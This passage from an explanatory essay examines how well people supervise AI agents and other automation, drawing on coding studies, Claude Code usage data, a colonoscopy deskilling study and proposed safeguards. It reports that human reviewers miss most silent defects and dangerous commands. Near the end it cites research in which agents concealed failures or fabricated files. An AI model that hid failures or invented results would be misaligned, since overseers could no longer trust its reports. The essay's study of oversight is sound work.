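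They also didn't realise how much they had missed. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, though one group had only seven people and the other six. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests that skill at the work matters more than experience with the tool, which is a reason to worry about people who supervise work they can't do themselves.

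An obvious failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people. Real supervisors may also do worse than these participants, because four of the six tasks contained a defect, and someone whose agent has been right for a month has less reason to be suspicious. But one participant said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher.

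A clearer display doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that uses a web browser, with 12 people in each. In the first, one participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to an online food order, but the basket contained only two. The last study tested a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. A study of 12 people could easily miss a moderate improvement in accuracy, but the result suggests that a display shouldn't be judged by how fast or confident its users are.

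### How experienced users supervise

People change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026 show that newer users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it about 750 times, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

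Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Someone who no longer approves actions beforehand can object only by interrupting. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Many interruptions had nothing to do with catching a mistake; in 17% of cases, for example, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. We can't tell from the interruption rate what share of serious errors people caught.

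Anthropic warns that these findings may not apply to other fields, because software is unusually easy to test before release. Checking a legal opinion may require as much expertise as writing it.

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used the automated check by default. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the software goes back to asking the user. This is very close to the arrangement Bainbridge described, in which the person gets the cases that the automation could not settle. Users may handle these requests better than routine ones, because a rare request after repeated blocks is a clear sign that something unusual is happening, but Anthropic's experiment tested only routine-looking requests.

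### Did AI make endoscopists worse?

The best-known evidence that AI affects people's unaided work comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The system was on some days and off others, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from before and after its introduction.

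In the three months before AI assistance was introduced, 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unaided examinations (226 of 795). In the three months after, the rate in unaided examinations was 22.4% (145 of 648). The difference was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, and other things changed too. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so a heavier workload might explain the decline. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the suspension of Poland's screening programme, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. The endoscopists' total workload may therefore have grown much less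 than the number of colonoscopies did, but the mix of patients may have changed in ways the researchers did not record.

The results with AI switched on are another reason for caution. Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without help before the system arrived, even though earlier randomised trials had found that AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. The endoscopists may have become less careful whether or not the AI was on, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The decline was also largest at the centres that had started with the highest rates, as we would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance.

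If AI did cause the decline, the doctors probably did not lose skill in the usual sense. They averaged almost 28 years' experience and still did nearly half of their examinations unaided, and three months seems too short for them to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they became less motivated and focused when working without AI. That would be a change of habit, like that of the drivers who looked away more after a few weeks with a Level 2 car, and it might be easier to reverse.

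The endoscopists also knew when the AI was off and did the whole examination themselves. The study therefore measured ordinary unaided work, which is only indirect evidence of how well someone would step in when AI makes a mistake.

### Noticing, understanding and acting

The chance that a person intervenes successfully is the product of three probabilities: that they notice the problem, that they understand it in time if they notice it, and that they do the right thing if they understand it in time.

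Suppose a good warning gives these probabilities values of 0.98, 0.9 and 0.9. The person then succeeds 79% of the time (0.98 × 0.9 × 0.9). Without a warning, they might notice only half the problems and have less time to understand them, so they would succeed 32% of the time (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9). These numbers are invented, but the same calculation can show what different safeguards would achieve.

| Safeguard | Notices | Understands in time | Acts rightly | Succeeds |
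|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 32% |
| More practice at the task | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.98 | 34% |
| More time to respond | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 41% |
| A warning, but no extra time | 0.98 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 62% |
| A warning and more time | 0.98 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 79% |

If people notice only half the problems, no amount of time or practice at responding can raise their success rate above 50%. Once there is a reliable warning, improving detection further helps little, so it makes more sense to improve how people understand problems and act on them. Practice may also help more than the table suggests, because people who know the work well are better at spotting problems.

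The programming experiment provides measured figures for a similar sequence. Participants ran a check that could reveal the silent defect in 35 of 71 cases (49%). They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 (86%) and fixed it in 26 of those 30 (87%). That is 37% of all cases, and they fixed two more defects in other ways. In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant had never run a check that could have revealed the defect, so teaching people to repair code faster would not have helped.

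A warning helps only if people take it in. If the testers in Anthropic's experiment had a 0.9 chance of understanding a dangerous command they had properly read, and a 0.9 chance of then refusing it, their 13.6% success rate would mean that they had properly read only about 17% of the dangerous commands. Although all the testers received a request, most of them were in practice closer to drivers who get no prompt to take over.

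### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Automating a check is a good option when designers can describe the danger in advance. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught only six dangerous commands that the automated check missed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Both missed another 110. Where mistakes could do serious harm, designers therefore need another way to limit the damage, such as restricting what the agent can reach. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, but its experiment gives little reason to expect much from a quick human check of a routine request.

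For processes that can be stopped, Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown when it is simple and cheap. An operator can shut the process down by hand if it can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is happening. If a failure develops within seconds, she says the response must be automatic, and the process should not be built if that response can't be made reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. The driving evidence supports her advice about failures that develop within seconds. Whether a few minutes would be enough for someone supervising an AI agent depends on how much of its work they have to reconstruct.

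It also seems sensible to ask people fewer, more important questions. People rejected 3% of permission requests but 39% of plans, which is consistent with this, although it doesn't prove that fewer requests would make people more careful.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists many other safeguards, including regular work without AI, rotating people between tasks, having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, and planting known errors to test whether reviewers catch them. It is a position paper that draws largely on research into other kinds of automation. Its proposals are reasonable to test, but there is little direct evidence that they work for people supervising agents.

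Planting errors is one such proposal that is hard to judge without trials. Planted errors would give reviewers practice and reveal who has stopped paying attention. But if the effect of an obvious failure fades after one correct task, a company would have to plant errors very often. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. A company could avoid some of this loss of trust by telling reviewers about each planted error afterwards. In the programming experiment, participants saw their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain some of that improvement.

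Mitchell and colleagues also describe a risk that ordinary car automation does not have. Developers may use people's approvals to train AI systems, so if tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward smooth explanations over correct work and make errors harder to notice. Mitchell and colleagues do not show that this has happened.

### When rare intervention can work

Bainbridge ended her paper more hopefully, writing that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. If a system stops safely, alerts a person early and shows what help is needed, someone who intervenes twice a year may do it well. The remote employees who advise stopped driverless taxis already work roughly like this.

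Some AI agents also stop on their own to ask for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

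Supervision can get worse while outcomes improve. Suppose a system makes 100 serious errors a year and people catch 60, so 40 get through. A better version makes 20, but its supervisors are out of practice and catch six, so 14 get through. The share of errors caught has fallen from 60% to 30%, but there is much less harm. This would not hold if the remaining errors were much more damaging than the ones the new version avoids.

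Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This difference is real but smaller when the agent can wait and somebody can reverse its actions.

The case for rare intervention is weakest when the system does not detect its own mistake. The safety driver in Tempe responded to an earlier alert but did not notice the pedestrian when there was no alert. An agent that requests human review only when its confidence is low will not request it for an error made with high confidence. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which agents concealed failures or fabricated files.

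A person watching live is unlikely to catch many such errors, but someone with more time might. A bank could have loan officers decide a random sample of applications themselves before they see the software's answer, then investigate every disagreement. The officers would know they had to decide, have enough time to do so, and stay in practice. They would still miss rare errors that fell outside the sample, and none of these studies tested such an arrangement. But people are fairly good at this kind of task, unlike watching for silent failures.
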